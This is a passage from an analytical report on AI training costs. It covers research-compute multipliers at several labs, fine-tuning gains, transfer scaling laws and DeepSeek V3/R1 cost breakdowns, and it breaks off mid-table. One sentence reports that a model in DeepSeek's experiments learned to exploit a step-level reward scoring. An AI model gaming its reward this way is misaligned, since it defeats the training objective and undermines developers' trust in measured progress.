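The spending totals for the Chinese companies are uncertain. Epoch AI's separate summary puts MiniMax's spending on research compute at $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025. Denain and Wu give a slightly lower figure for a period that also includes the previous quarter. If their figure omits a quarter, adding one at the average rate would bring the total to $189 million and cut MiniMax's share to 17%. For Z.ai, the two sets of figures together imply spending of $33 million in the second half of 2024 and $183 million in the next six months. Different accounting definitions might explain both mismatches. Z.ai's $216 million also covers only fees paid to outside computing suppliers, not research on the company's own hardware. A fuller total would make the shares smaller and the multipliers larger.

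### Why 10 does not refute 2.2

The multipliers of 10, 4 and 8 are not directly comparable with the lower range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assumed for GPT-4. The older range is the compute used to develop one model divided by the compute used in its final run. The newer figures are a company's total spending on research compute in a year divided by its spending on the final runs of the models it released. That total includes basic research, unreleased models and early work on later models.

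At a fast-growing company, early work on later models can greatly inflate the multiplier calculated from company-wide spending. OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a company growing at that rate spends $100 million on its final run this year, it will spend $300 million on next year's. If experiments for each model cost 1.2 times as much as its final run, the true multiplier for each model is 2.2. But if the company does those experiments a year ahead, it will spend $360 million on them this year in addition to the $100 million final run, so the company-wide multiplier will be 4.6. If the true multiplier were 4, the company-wide multiplier would be 10.

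OpenAI's figure is therefore compatible with the top of the older range. It fits the middle of that range less well, since a six-month lead raises 2.2 to 3.1 and a full year's lead raises it only to 4.6. The rest would have to come from basic research and unreleased models, or from a higher multiplier for each model.

The multiplier may also change as AI takes over more research work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the relation between researchers and experiments:

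software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Doubling labour, for example by giving researchers AI assistants, multiplies progress by only 1.46 if compute stays the same, while doubling both doubles progress. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments, and its multiplier will rise unless spending on final runs grows as quickly. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, although Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion does not depend on them.

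### Spending and operations

These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably different. A final run keeps its chips busy for weeks, while experiments leave them idle more often as researchers wait between runs, fix errors and restart failed jobs. A dollar therefore buys fewer operations when spent on experiments than on a final run.

If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs on the same chips, OpenAI's final runs would account for 17.5% of its research FLOP instead of 9.6%, and its multiplier would fall from 10.4 to 5.7. MiniMax's would fall from 4.4 to 2.7 and Z.ai's from 8.1 to 4.6. The factor of one half is illustrative, because Denain and Wu do not estimate the difference. A forecaster who multiplies a final run's FLOP by 10 and then converts the result to dollars at the final run's utilisation is confusing the spending multiplier with the FLOP multiplier.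 It is safer to price the final run first and then apply the spending multiplier.

### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A company behind the frontier can avoid repeating others' experiments by reading research papers, hiring people who know what worked, studying how a rival's model behaves or training on its outputs. Even knowing that something is possible helps a company decide where to concentrate its effort. If this saves a lot of compute, final runs should take up a larger share of research spending at a follower than at a pioneer.

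Some followers have moved fast. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

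The three companies' accounts support the idea less. Z.ai is a follower, but its share of 12.3% is only slightly higher than OpenAI's 9.6%, and the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about GPT-4.5 alone. MiniMax's 22.6% fits the prediction better, and Anthropic's statement that MiniMax collected millions of Claude's answers would help explain it. But much of the gap between MiniMax and OpenAI comes from Hailuo, a video model that text from Claude could have improved very little. MiniMax's other models, where copying should have helped most, have a share of perhaps 12% to 18%.

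Comparing shares is also a weak test. A follower that saves money on some experiments may spend it on others, which leaves the share unchanged despite the saving. In absolute terms, excluding final runs, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute, 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. A better test would compare what each company spent to reach the same capability threshold, but this can't be worked out from the accounts, which cover all of a company's projects.

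Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Followers need time to work out which methods matter, and a new training run may take another three months, during which the leader moves ahead. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially when followers publish their models. These objections apply mainly to a company trying to catch up with the leader. If the goal is instead to reach a fixed capability threshold, the delay affects the date more than the cost.

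### Accounts published since March 2026

Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI would supply more data. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the filing, reports that SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, listed in June 2026 and that OpenAI is now expected to list in 2027.

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that compute as a whole cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. The figures from the filing are not divided by use. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent roughly $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Estimating the share spent on final training runs would also require knowing the training compute of Anthropic's models, and the company has stopped disclosing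 the details needed to estimate this for several of its largest models.

In September 2026, Anthropic began to publish figures on how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of research compute in the week of 13–20 July, and research carried out by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. These categories don't separate experiments from final runs. A single week would also be a poor basis for estimating final runs' share of compute, because a large run can occupy a cluster for months and then stop.

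OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving a larger share to research in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, including about $8 billion for research. If final runs still took a tenth of the research budget, they cost about $800 million that year.

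The Chinese companies have reported higher research spending, but these totals include staff costs. MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, up 139% from a year earlier, according to 卜 in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan (about $300 million), up 34%, according to 李 in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*.

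Z.ai's latest models also show how a company can get several products from one expensive run. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, with a further month of reinforcement learning on long tasks, according to *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (吕, 2026). Z.ai says this raised its completion rate on coding tasks by more than 50%. In Denain and Wu's method, GLM-5.3 would add only that month's training to the cost of final runs, while all the experiments behind it would go into the research total, so a company that works this way could have a high multiplier without wasting money.

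### What to add for experiments and failures

The right allowance for experiments and failed runs depends on who is building the model and whether the forecaster wants the cost of one model or of the organisation that produces it. The ranges below combine the company accounts with the older evidence on single models. They cover only compute, not staff or data.

| Developer | What to multiply | Multiplier | Example |
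|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer, one model | final run | 2.2 to 4 | $490 million becomes $1.1–2.0 billion |
| Pioneer, whole research programme | all final runs | about 10 | $490 million becomes $4.9 billion |
| Follower, one model | final run | about 2, range 1.2 to 4 | $4.8 million becomes about $10 million |
| Follower, whole research programme | all final runs | 4 to 8 | $4.8 million becomes $19–38 million |
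| Adapter | adaptation only | number of attempts | $300 becomes $6,000 after 20 equal attempts |

The lower part of the old range looks too optimistic for a company working at a new scale, which has no recipe to follow. The figure of 1.2 is close to a minimum for GPT-3 and leaves out failures. The higher multiplier of 10 is appropriate for estimating the research budget a company needs to stay at the frontier. It would overstate the cost of producing one particular model, and it comes from a single company in a single year.

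A follower that wants only one model can plan for about twice the cost of the final run, which matches the ratio for OPT-175B. The reported cost of Olmo 3 was also about twice the dollar formula's estimate for its pretraining, although the reported cost and the estimate do not cover the same work. A follower that plans to keep releasing models should expect costs closer to those of MiniMax and Z.ai.

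The three companies' spending is a poor guide to an adapter's costs, because an adapter starts from a model that somebody else has finished. The adapter's experiments test only the adaptation, so their cost depends on the size of the adaptation run, not on the cost of pretraining. Multiplying the base model's $4.8 million by 2 or 10 would include failures that the adapter never paid for. For small jobs, counting the attempts directly is better. For example, trying five learning rates on each of four datasets takes 20 runs, which cost $6,000 at $300 each.

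A large adaptation, such as a month of reinforcement learning on a big cluster, is too expensive to repeat 20 times, so a developer will test settings on shorter runs first. It may still lose a full attempt, as Bloomberg did when it trained its finance model, BloombergGPT, from scratch. For an adaptation of that size, a follower's multiplier of about 2, applied only to the cost of the adaptation, is a reasonable starting point.

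## How much pretraining a fine-tuned improvement is worth

A developer who spends $6,000 on 20 fine-tuning runs may end up with a model that scores better on some test. To compare this with training from scratch, a forecaster needs to know how much extra pretraining would have raised the score by the same amount. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the answer the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

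1. Measure the score of a model pretrained with compute *C*.
2. Measure the score of the same model after fine-tuning.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* at which pretraining alone would reach the second score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

The third step needs a curve of score against training compute. Epoch AI has one for GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, so fine-tuning that adds 12 points has a gain of 10, and fine-tuning that adds 6 has a gain of about 3.2, the square root of 10.

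Often there are too few models to draw a curve, and comparing two models gives only a lower or upper limit on the gain. Davidson and colleagues make such comparisons for Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, cleaned to keep their formulas intact. PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. On the competition problems in MATH, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the plain 540-billion-parameter one, so the gain was more than 540 ÷ 8, or about 67. On the easier GSM8K, even the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model fell slightly short of the largest PaLM, so the gain was below 540 ÷ 62, or about 9, and a fitted line gives an estimate of 5. The fine-tuning took 710,000 chip-hours, about 10% of the 7.4 million used for pretraining.

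A gain can be expressed in dollars. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model in the earlier example cost $4.8 million, and fine-tuning it cost $300. If the fine-tuning had a gain of 10 on some test, a developer who didn't fine-tune would have to spend 10 times as much on pretraining, or $48 million, to get the same score.

### Gains on older models

Davidson and colleagues estimated gains for methods that researchers published between 2020 and 2023, mostly on models of GPT-3's generation. Those that involve fine-tuning include:

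| What the fine-tuning taught | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none in translation | 0.1% |
| Browsing the web to answer questions (WebGPT) | about 13 | 0.01% |
| Judging which of 100 maths solutions is right | over 26 | 0.05% |
| Maths and science from cleaned papers (Minerva) | over 67 on MATH; about 5 on GSM8K | 10% |
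| Imitating a stronger model's explanations (Orca) | about 10 | 2.5% |
| Solving coding puzzles that the model wrote itself | over 22 | 0.04% |
| Following instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 in human preference; none on many language tests | 0.3% |

Most of these gains are above 5, and most required less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. But these compute figures cover only fine-tuning. Using a model to rate maths solutions, for example, also multiplies the compute needed for each answer by about 200, because the system has to write and rate 100 candidates.

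The estimated gains are probably too high. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and usually relied on one paper per method, written by people with a reason to pick benchmarks on which the method did well. The comparisons also rely on model families like PaLM and GPT-3, whose developers trained every size on the same number of tokens. The largest models were therefore trained on too little data for their size and scored lower than they would have if the same compute had been better divided between model size and data. This understates the benefit of more pretraining and makes fine-tuning look better by comparison. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they used newer models to repeat their estimate for prompting models to reason step by step.

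A very high gain on a test may also mean that pretraining hardly helps on it. The same fitted line gives a gain of 5 for GSM8K and 1,700 for MATH, and Davidson and colleagues consider the second figure implausible.

A developer also cannot expect the same gains today. Most open-weight models now come in a version that already follows instructions and uses tools, so a developer who starts from that version gets those improvements at no cost.

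A more recent estimate comes from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that the improvement on GPQA Diamond from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o1, its likely successor, was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 9. The extra training probably took less than 20% of the original compute. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimated multiplier was about 10, but it ranged from 1 to 100 depending on the test and the length of the reasoning. Roughly half of the improvement came from training and half from letting the model think for longer, which the user pays for with every answer. All these estimates depend on guesses about which base model each reasoning model started from.

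### One benchmark and general ability

More pretraining improves nearly everything a language model does, while fine-tuning mostly improves what it targets, so a gain of 20 on one benchmark does not make a model as capable overall as one with 20 times the pretraining. Toolformer got no better at translation even though one of its tools was a translator. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 is in how often people preferred its answers, which is what its training optimised.

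Reasoning training has had broader effects. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their predecessors on all the benchmarks it tracks, and only about 10% showed essentially no improvement. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken were among the tasks that improved least. But benchmarks tend to have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the share of all tasks without improvement is probably higher.

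If a capability threshold requires several abilities at once, the smallest gain matters most. A model with a gain of 67 in competition maths and 1 in translation is no closer to a threshold that requires both if it fell short in translation. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining several enhancements aimed at the same task yields much less than the product of their separate gains, though they had too little data to check.

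### How much data pretraining saves

Pretraining can also be valued in data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models of many sizes to write Python code. Some started from scratch and others had first been through pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much more Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss, which is the error in predicting the next token. The saving followed a simple law:

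data saved = *k* × (fine-tuning data)^α × (parameters)^β

For English to Python, with data in characters, *k* is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. A model with 100 million parameters then gives these results:

| Python used for fine-tuning | Python saved | Saved per character used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million characters | 250 million | 250 |
| 10 million | 379 million | 38 |
| 100 million | 574 million | 5.7 |

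The formula can be far off in individual cases. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, it predicts that pretraining saves about 470 times that amount of data, but the measured saving was about 1,000 times.

The table shows why fine-tuning is attractive when specialist data is scarce, and why its advantage fades as more becomes available. Ten times more Python data raises the saving by a factor of only 1.5, while a model ten times larger raises it by a factor of 2.4, about as much as 100 times more fine-tuning data would.

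Fine-tuning saves training data only if the base model is already available. Pretraining used 24 billion characters of English, nearly 100 times the 250 million characters of Python it saved in the first row. If pretraining is counted, a developer who wanted just one Python model and could get enough Python would do better to train from scratch.

The law holds only while the fine-tuning data is less than about a tenth of what would bring the model close to its best possible performance. Beyond that, pretraining can hurt performance. With more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models, of about a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch than after pretraining on English. Some pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, as if pretraining had hardened the weights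 so that they could no longer adapt to new data. They did not try hard to fix it by adjusting the training settings, and they caution that large models may behave differently.

The content of the pretraining data also matters. When half of it was code in other programming languages, the saving in the first row rose to 867 million characters. But the experiments covered only transfer from English to Python, with or without other code in the pretraining data.

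Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on five kinds of data, starting from 15 points in its pretraining. He fitted a different law:

loss = (*A* × *p*^−α + *G*) × *f*^−β + *E*

In this formula, *p* is the number of pretraining steps, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data and *E* is the error that no training can remove. The transfer gap, *G*, is what remains of the bracket after unlimited pretraining. It ranged from 0.17 for mathematics papers to 2.57 for biographies from an invented world. For these two datasets, the term with *p* had shrunk to 0.04 or 0.05 by the end of the model's actual pretraining. Unlimited further pretraining would therefore cut the loss above *E* by about a fifth for mathematics but only 2% for the biographies. For material like the biographies, a developer should spend money on more fine-tuning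 examples rather than on a base model with more pretraining of the same kind.

A low gap does not always mean pretraining is useful. A domestic cat's genome had a gap of 0.55, lower than a statistics textbook's 1.31, probably because the sequence has little structure for any model to learn. Barnett's fine-tuning sets were tiny and his model was small by current standards, so the law is better for comparing kinds of data than for predicting the cost of a real project.

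### Reusing and expanding a model

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, collected estimates of how much training compute several techniques save, for use in laws that regulate models by that compute. The estimates are convenient because each is a single number or range, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The weakest is for fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that fine-tuning produces a detectable improvement of about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. No fine-tuning experiment lies behind this figure. It comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, which describes how loss falls as pretraining grows. In that law's data, loss varied by about 1% between runs, so a fall of 2% would be statistically significant. Assuming that loss falls with the 0.15th power of compute, the required increase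 is

0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) = 1.144

or 14.4% more compute. The 2% is a change in loss and not in any test score. The calculation also treats all of the loss as removable, although the Chinchilla law includes a fixed part that no amount of compute can reduce, so a real fall of 2% would take more compute than this. And as a minimum for useful fine-tuning, 14.4% is far too high. Every method in the table of older gains used less, most of them by a factor of more than 100.

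Reusing a model is estimated to reduce training compute by a factor of up to about 10. This estimate covers distillation and two ways of training a new reinforcement-learning agent with help from an old one. In one experiment, the new agent needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch. Another found savings of a factor of 10 to 15 for matching the old agent, but only 2 to 5 for surpassing it. For language models, much of the evidence shows that the student was smaller than its teacher, by a factor of 7.5 in one case, which is not the same as a saving in training compute. A direct comparison of distilled and ordinary language models found a saving of 60%, or a factor of 2.5. None of these figures includes the training of the teacher or old agent.

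Expansion means adding new parameters to a trained model and then continuing to train the larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20% to 76%, equivalent to a factor of 1.25 to 4.2. These figures come from experiments that compared expanded models with models trained from scratch. The 76% is for an image model, and the study that found it also found 60% for a small GPT and 39% for BERT, an early language model. Other teams got about 22% with GPT-2 and 45% with BERT. All of these models are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a current frontier model, so the range is weak evidence of what expansion would save at that size.

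### Exchanging training compute for running compute

A developer can also get a better score from the same model by using more compute on each answer, by letting it reason for longer or by choosing the best of many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can substitute for increasing training compute about 100 times. In mathematics and coding, where answers are easier to check, using 100,000 to a million times as much compute per answer can substitute for increasing training compute 1,000 to 10,000 times.

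*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in compute per answer is worth about a fivefold increase in pretraining compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The rule is based on earlier studies that found values between 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude.

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that solves programming problems, fits Ord's rule well. The rule predicts that 1,000 times as many attempts per problem should help as much as 126 times as much training compute. According to Davidson and colleagues, a version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 attempts, even though the larger model had used about 100 times as much training compute.

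Using more compute per answer is cheaper than a larger pretraining run only if the model gives few enough answers. By Ord's rule, matching a tenfold larger pretraining run takes 27 times as much compute per answer. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that avoids $43 million of extra pretraining. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, each improved answer costs 27 cents, and the saving is gone after about 170 million answers, or somewhat later if the larger model would also have cost more to run. A company with a popular product would reach that number, but for someone who needs only a few thousand good answers, running compute is by far the cheaper way to a higher score. That may be exactly the kind of actor a risk forecaster is worried about.

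Many methods reach a plateau beyond which more attempts or longer reasoning do not help, and Ord notes that raising the plateau takes research. A reasoning model's compute-equivalent gain of 10 already includes the effect of longer thinking, so a forecaster who multiplies it by a separate factor for the compute used to run the model counts part of the improvement twice.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

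These conversion rates are useful only if fine-tuning can reach the capability threshold. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

Much of the evidence comes from giving a model many attempts at each problem. The share of problems it solves at least once in *k* attempts is called pass@*k*. Suppose training raises a base model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 1% to 50%. That is a large gain in pass@1, but the base model already had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so training adds little to pass@256.

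In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often improved pass@1, but that the base models matched or overtook the trained ones when both had many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard training might have this limit. If every attempt at a problem fails, training has no correct answer to strengthen, so the model learns least from the problems that require something new. To get past this limit, the paper proposes a curriculum, in which training follows a planned sequence.

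*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes a stronger sceptical view, that no post-training can bring out an ability the model never acquired in pretraining. Its main evidence is that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples matched an early OpenAI reasoning model. Such a small dataset could hardly have taught the model to reason, which suggests that the ability was already there. But that one case does not show that larger or different training could never add an ability. Continued pretraining on trillions of tokens, for example, is also adaptation, and it differs from pretraining mainly in its starting point.

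Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which words reinforcement learning changes. They trained a four-billion-parameter model and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's choice of token only where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%.

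The result shows that training changed few decisions, but not whether the base model could have made those decisions itself. Using the base model's own top choice at the same positions raised pass@1 only to 14.7%, against 18.4% with the trained model's choices. With 16 attempts per problem, the trained model still solved more problems than its base, 40% against 30%. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models did best, solving 67.5% of the problems against 61.4% for the trained model alone. The trained model had evidently lost some variety that the base still had.

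Yuan and colleagues (2025), by contrast, argue that reinforcement learning combines skills from pretraining into new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that this happens because training improves steps the model can already do until it can complete long chains of them. The arithmetic makes this plausible. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the whole chain about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. Someone who tests only the complete task would see what looks like a new ability, even though training only made each step more reliable.

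Chess is a cleaner test because a program can judge every move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes models of up to a billion parameters that were pretrained on human games and then trained on puzzles with reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. For the larger models, the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts hardly changed. Even the gains on hard puzzles may not show that reinforcement learning added a new ability, because sampling the pretrained model enough times would also turn up a move with a probability of 4%.

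The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that reinforcement learning works on abilities the base model shows at least occasionally, but they differ over whether combining those abilities reliably counts as a new one. Tests that allow many attempts also reward luck, because an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which a model can get right without a sound solution.

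A more serious gap in the evidence is that these experiments used small models and modest training. Reflection AI used about twice as many chip-hours for Beam's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. A limit that appears after a short run on a four-billion-parameter model may not apply to a run as large as Beam's.

### When the base model is far from the threshold

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities reliable, a forecaster can test a base model by sampling many answers to the tasks that define the threshold. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is a good candidate for cheap fine-tuning. If the model never succeeds, no amount of spending on reinforcement learning will get it to the threshold, and the relevant cost is that of a stronger base model, which somebody must either pretrain or publish.

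If reinforcement learning can build new abilities, it can reach a distant threshold, but the compute required rises steeply with the distance. In the chess experiments, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added a roughly constant amount to the score until the model neared its limit. If that amount were 5 percentage points, closing a 10-point gap would take 100 times the compute, and a 20-point gap would take 10,000 times.

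Chess models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more data improved faster. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. For the chess models, the best split of a fixed compute budget was about 20% for reinforcement learning at 50 million parameters and 28% at 680 million. So even on the optimistic view, a developer who needs a large improvement usually needs a better base model as well.

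Distillation is less restricted, because the teacher's answers can contain solutions that the student would never have produced. But it requires a teacher that is already past the threshold, so it can't produce the first model to get past it.

The best results that adapters have actually achieved give a rough guide to how far a base model can go. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used the scores of several thousand open-weight models to estimate the level that only the top 2% exceed after post-training, for any given amount of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $1.6 million at the prices used earlier, their estimates include:

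| Test | Score that the top 2% exceed |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge across many subjects) | 56% |
| MATH, hardest level | 54% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42% |

On MMLU-Pro, base models without any post-training were already close to this level. They were far below it on MATH and IFEval, so adaptation had improved scores most on those two tests. From mid-2024 to early 2025, the levels for MMLU-Pro and GPQA stayed nearly the same, while the level for MATH kept rising as methods improved.

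These results come from adaptations people have tried, mostly on small budgets, and a more expensive one could beat them. They still suggest that a developer with a base model of this size will probably have to pay for a larger one to reach 80% on MMLU-Pro, while a better method of adaptation may be enough to reach 80% on the hardest MATH problems.

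## DeepSeek-R1 and low-cost reasoning models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Its benchmark scores were close to those of OpenAI's o1, and its reported low cost helped set off a sharp fall in technology shares. DeepSeek has since published the cost of training R1, as it had already done for V3, the model R1 was built on. Few developers disclose this much, but each figure covers only one stage of development. R1's figure excludes the cost of training V3. DeepSeek then used R1's answers to train smaller models, whose cost looks even lower because it excludes the cost of training both V3 and R1.

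### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip-hours for each stage and prices them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
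| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to long documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment changes or removes one part of a recipe to measure its effect. The total also excludes staff and data collection costs. Many readers still took $5.6 million to be the full cost of the model, a mistake that Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* tried to correct.

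The published details don't support some people's suspicion that DeepSeek understated the cost of even the final run. By the standard formula, training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that doing this in the reported chip-hours would require about 23% of the H800's peak speed in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used, which is unremarkable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10% below the reported number. Its dollar estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed a much lower price per chip-hour.

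*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that training Apertus-70B, a dense model, on roughly 15 trillion tokens took about 6 million chip-hours on Nvidia H200s. That is 2.2 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3 took, for a model with 1.9 times as many active parameters.

Epoch AI found it more surprising that V3 had cost so much, and attributed this to the mixture-of-experts design. In every layer with experts, V3 sends each token to eight of them, most of which are on other chips. Sending the data to the experts once over the cluster's ordinary network would take about 11 days over the whole run. The results must also come back, and the backward pass repeats the traffic, so communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of pretraining. DeepSeek avoided this by moving data while the chips were calculating and by steering tokens towards experts on nearby chips. A developer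 who copied V3's design without this engineering would pay for many more chip-hours.

### The $294,000 reasoning stage

DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The bill again assumes $2 per H800-hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
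| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero was an intermediate model that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and DeepSeek used simple rules to reward answers that were correct and in the right format. After 10,400 steps, its score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

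DeepSeek therefore went back to V3's base model and used R1-Zero to help make training examples for it. R1 went through a small round of fine-tuning on cleaned-up reasoning, then reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on about 805,000 examples, and finally more reinforcement learning. These steps cost an extra $92,000 and hardly changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%, but they raised the score for following precise instructions from 47% to 83% and brought large gains in programming. Someone whose capability threshold was a mathematics score could have stopped at R1-Zero, after spending $202,000.

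The cost figure excludes earlier experiments and the work of the people who rewrote and checked training examples. In those experiments, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. It had more success with larger models, including one of about 30 billion parameters that it trained on older A100 chips. It also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, but abandoned this because correct steps were hard to define and the model learned to exploit the scoring.

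The official training of DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.576 million and that of R1 cost another $294,000, for a total of $5.87 million. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) gives R1's reported training cost as under $6 million, which is close to the cost of all the final runs for both models. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* uses the smaller figure, which is the marginal cost for a developer who already had V3.

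The development of V3 and R1 overlapped, because V3's post-training used reasoning examples from an earlier model in the R1 series. R1 started from the base version of V3, before that post-training, but DeepSeek also used the finished V3 to rewrite and judge some of R1's training examples. The cost figures for V3 and R1 do not show what the earlier reasoning model cost.

The headline cost of MiniMax's reasoning model M1 also leaves out earlier training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists $530,000 for three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s. Before that, MiniMax had continued pretraining an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. With 46 billion active parameters, this takes about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $3.3 million at the 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour used in earlier examples. The continued pretraining therefore cost about six times as much as the reinforcement learning,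 and neither figure includes the original model's pretraining.

### Was reasoning 5% of the compute or 20%?

R1's $294,000 is 5% of the combined training cost. Erben and colleagues' study for the European Commission puts post-training at approximately 20% of R1's compute. That figure comes from a January 2025 article by Epoch AI, published eight months before DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost.

At that time, outsiders could read the number of training steps and the length of the answers off DeepSeek's charts, but not the number of answers per step. Epoch AI borrowed that number from an earlier DeepSeek project, and warned that it was the largest source of uncertainty. It turned out to be far too high:

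| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
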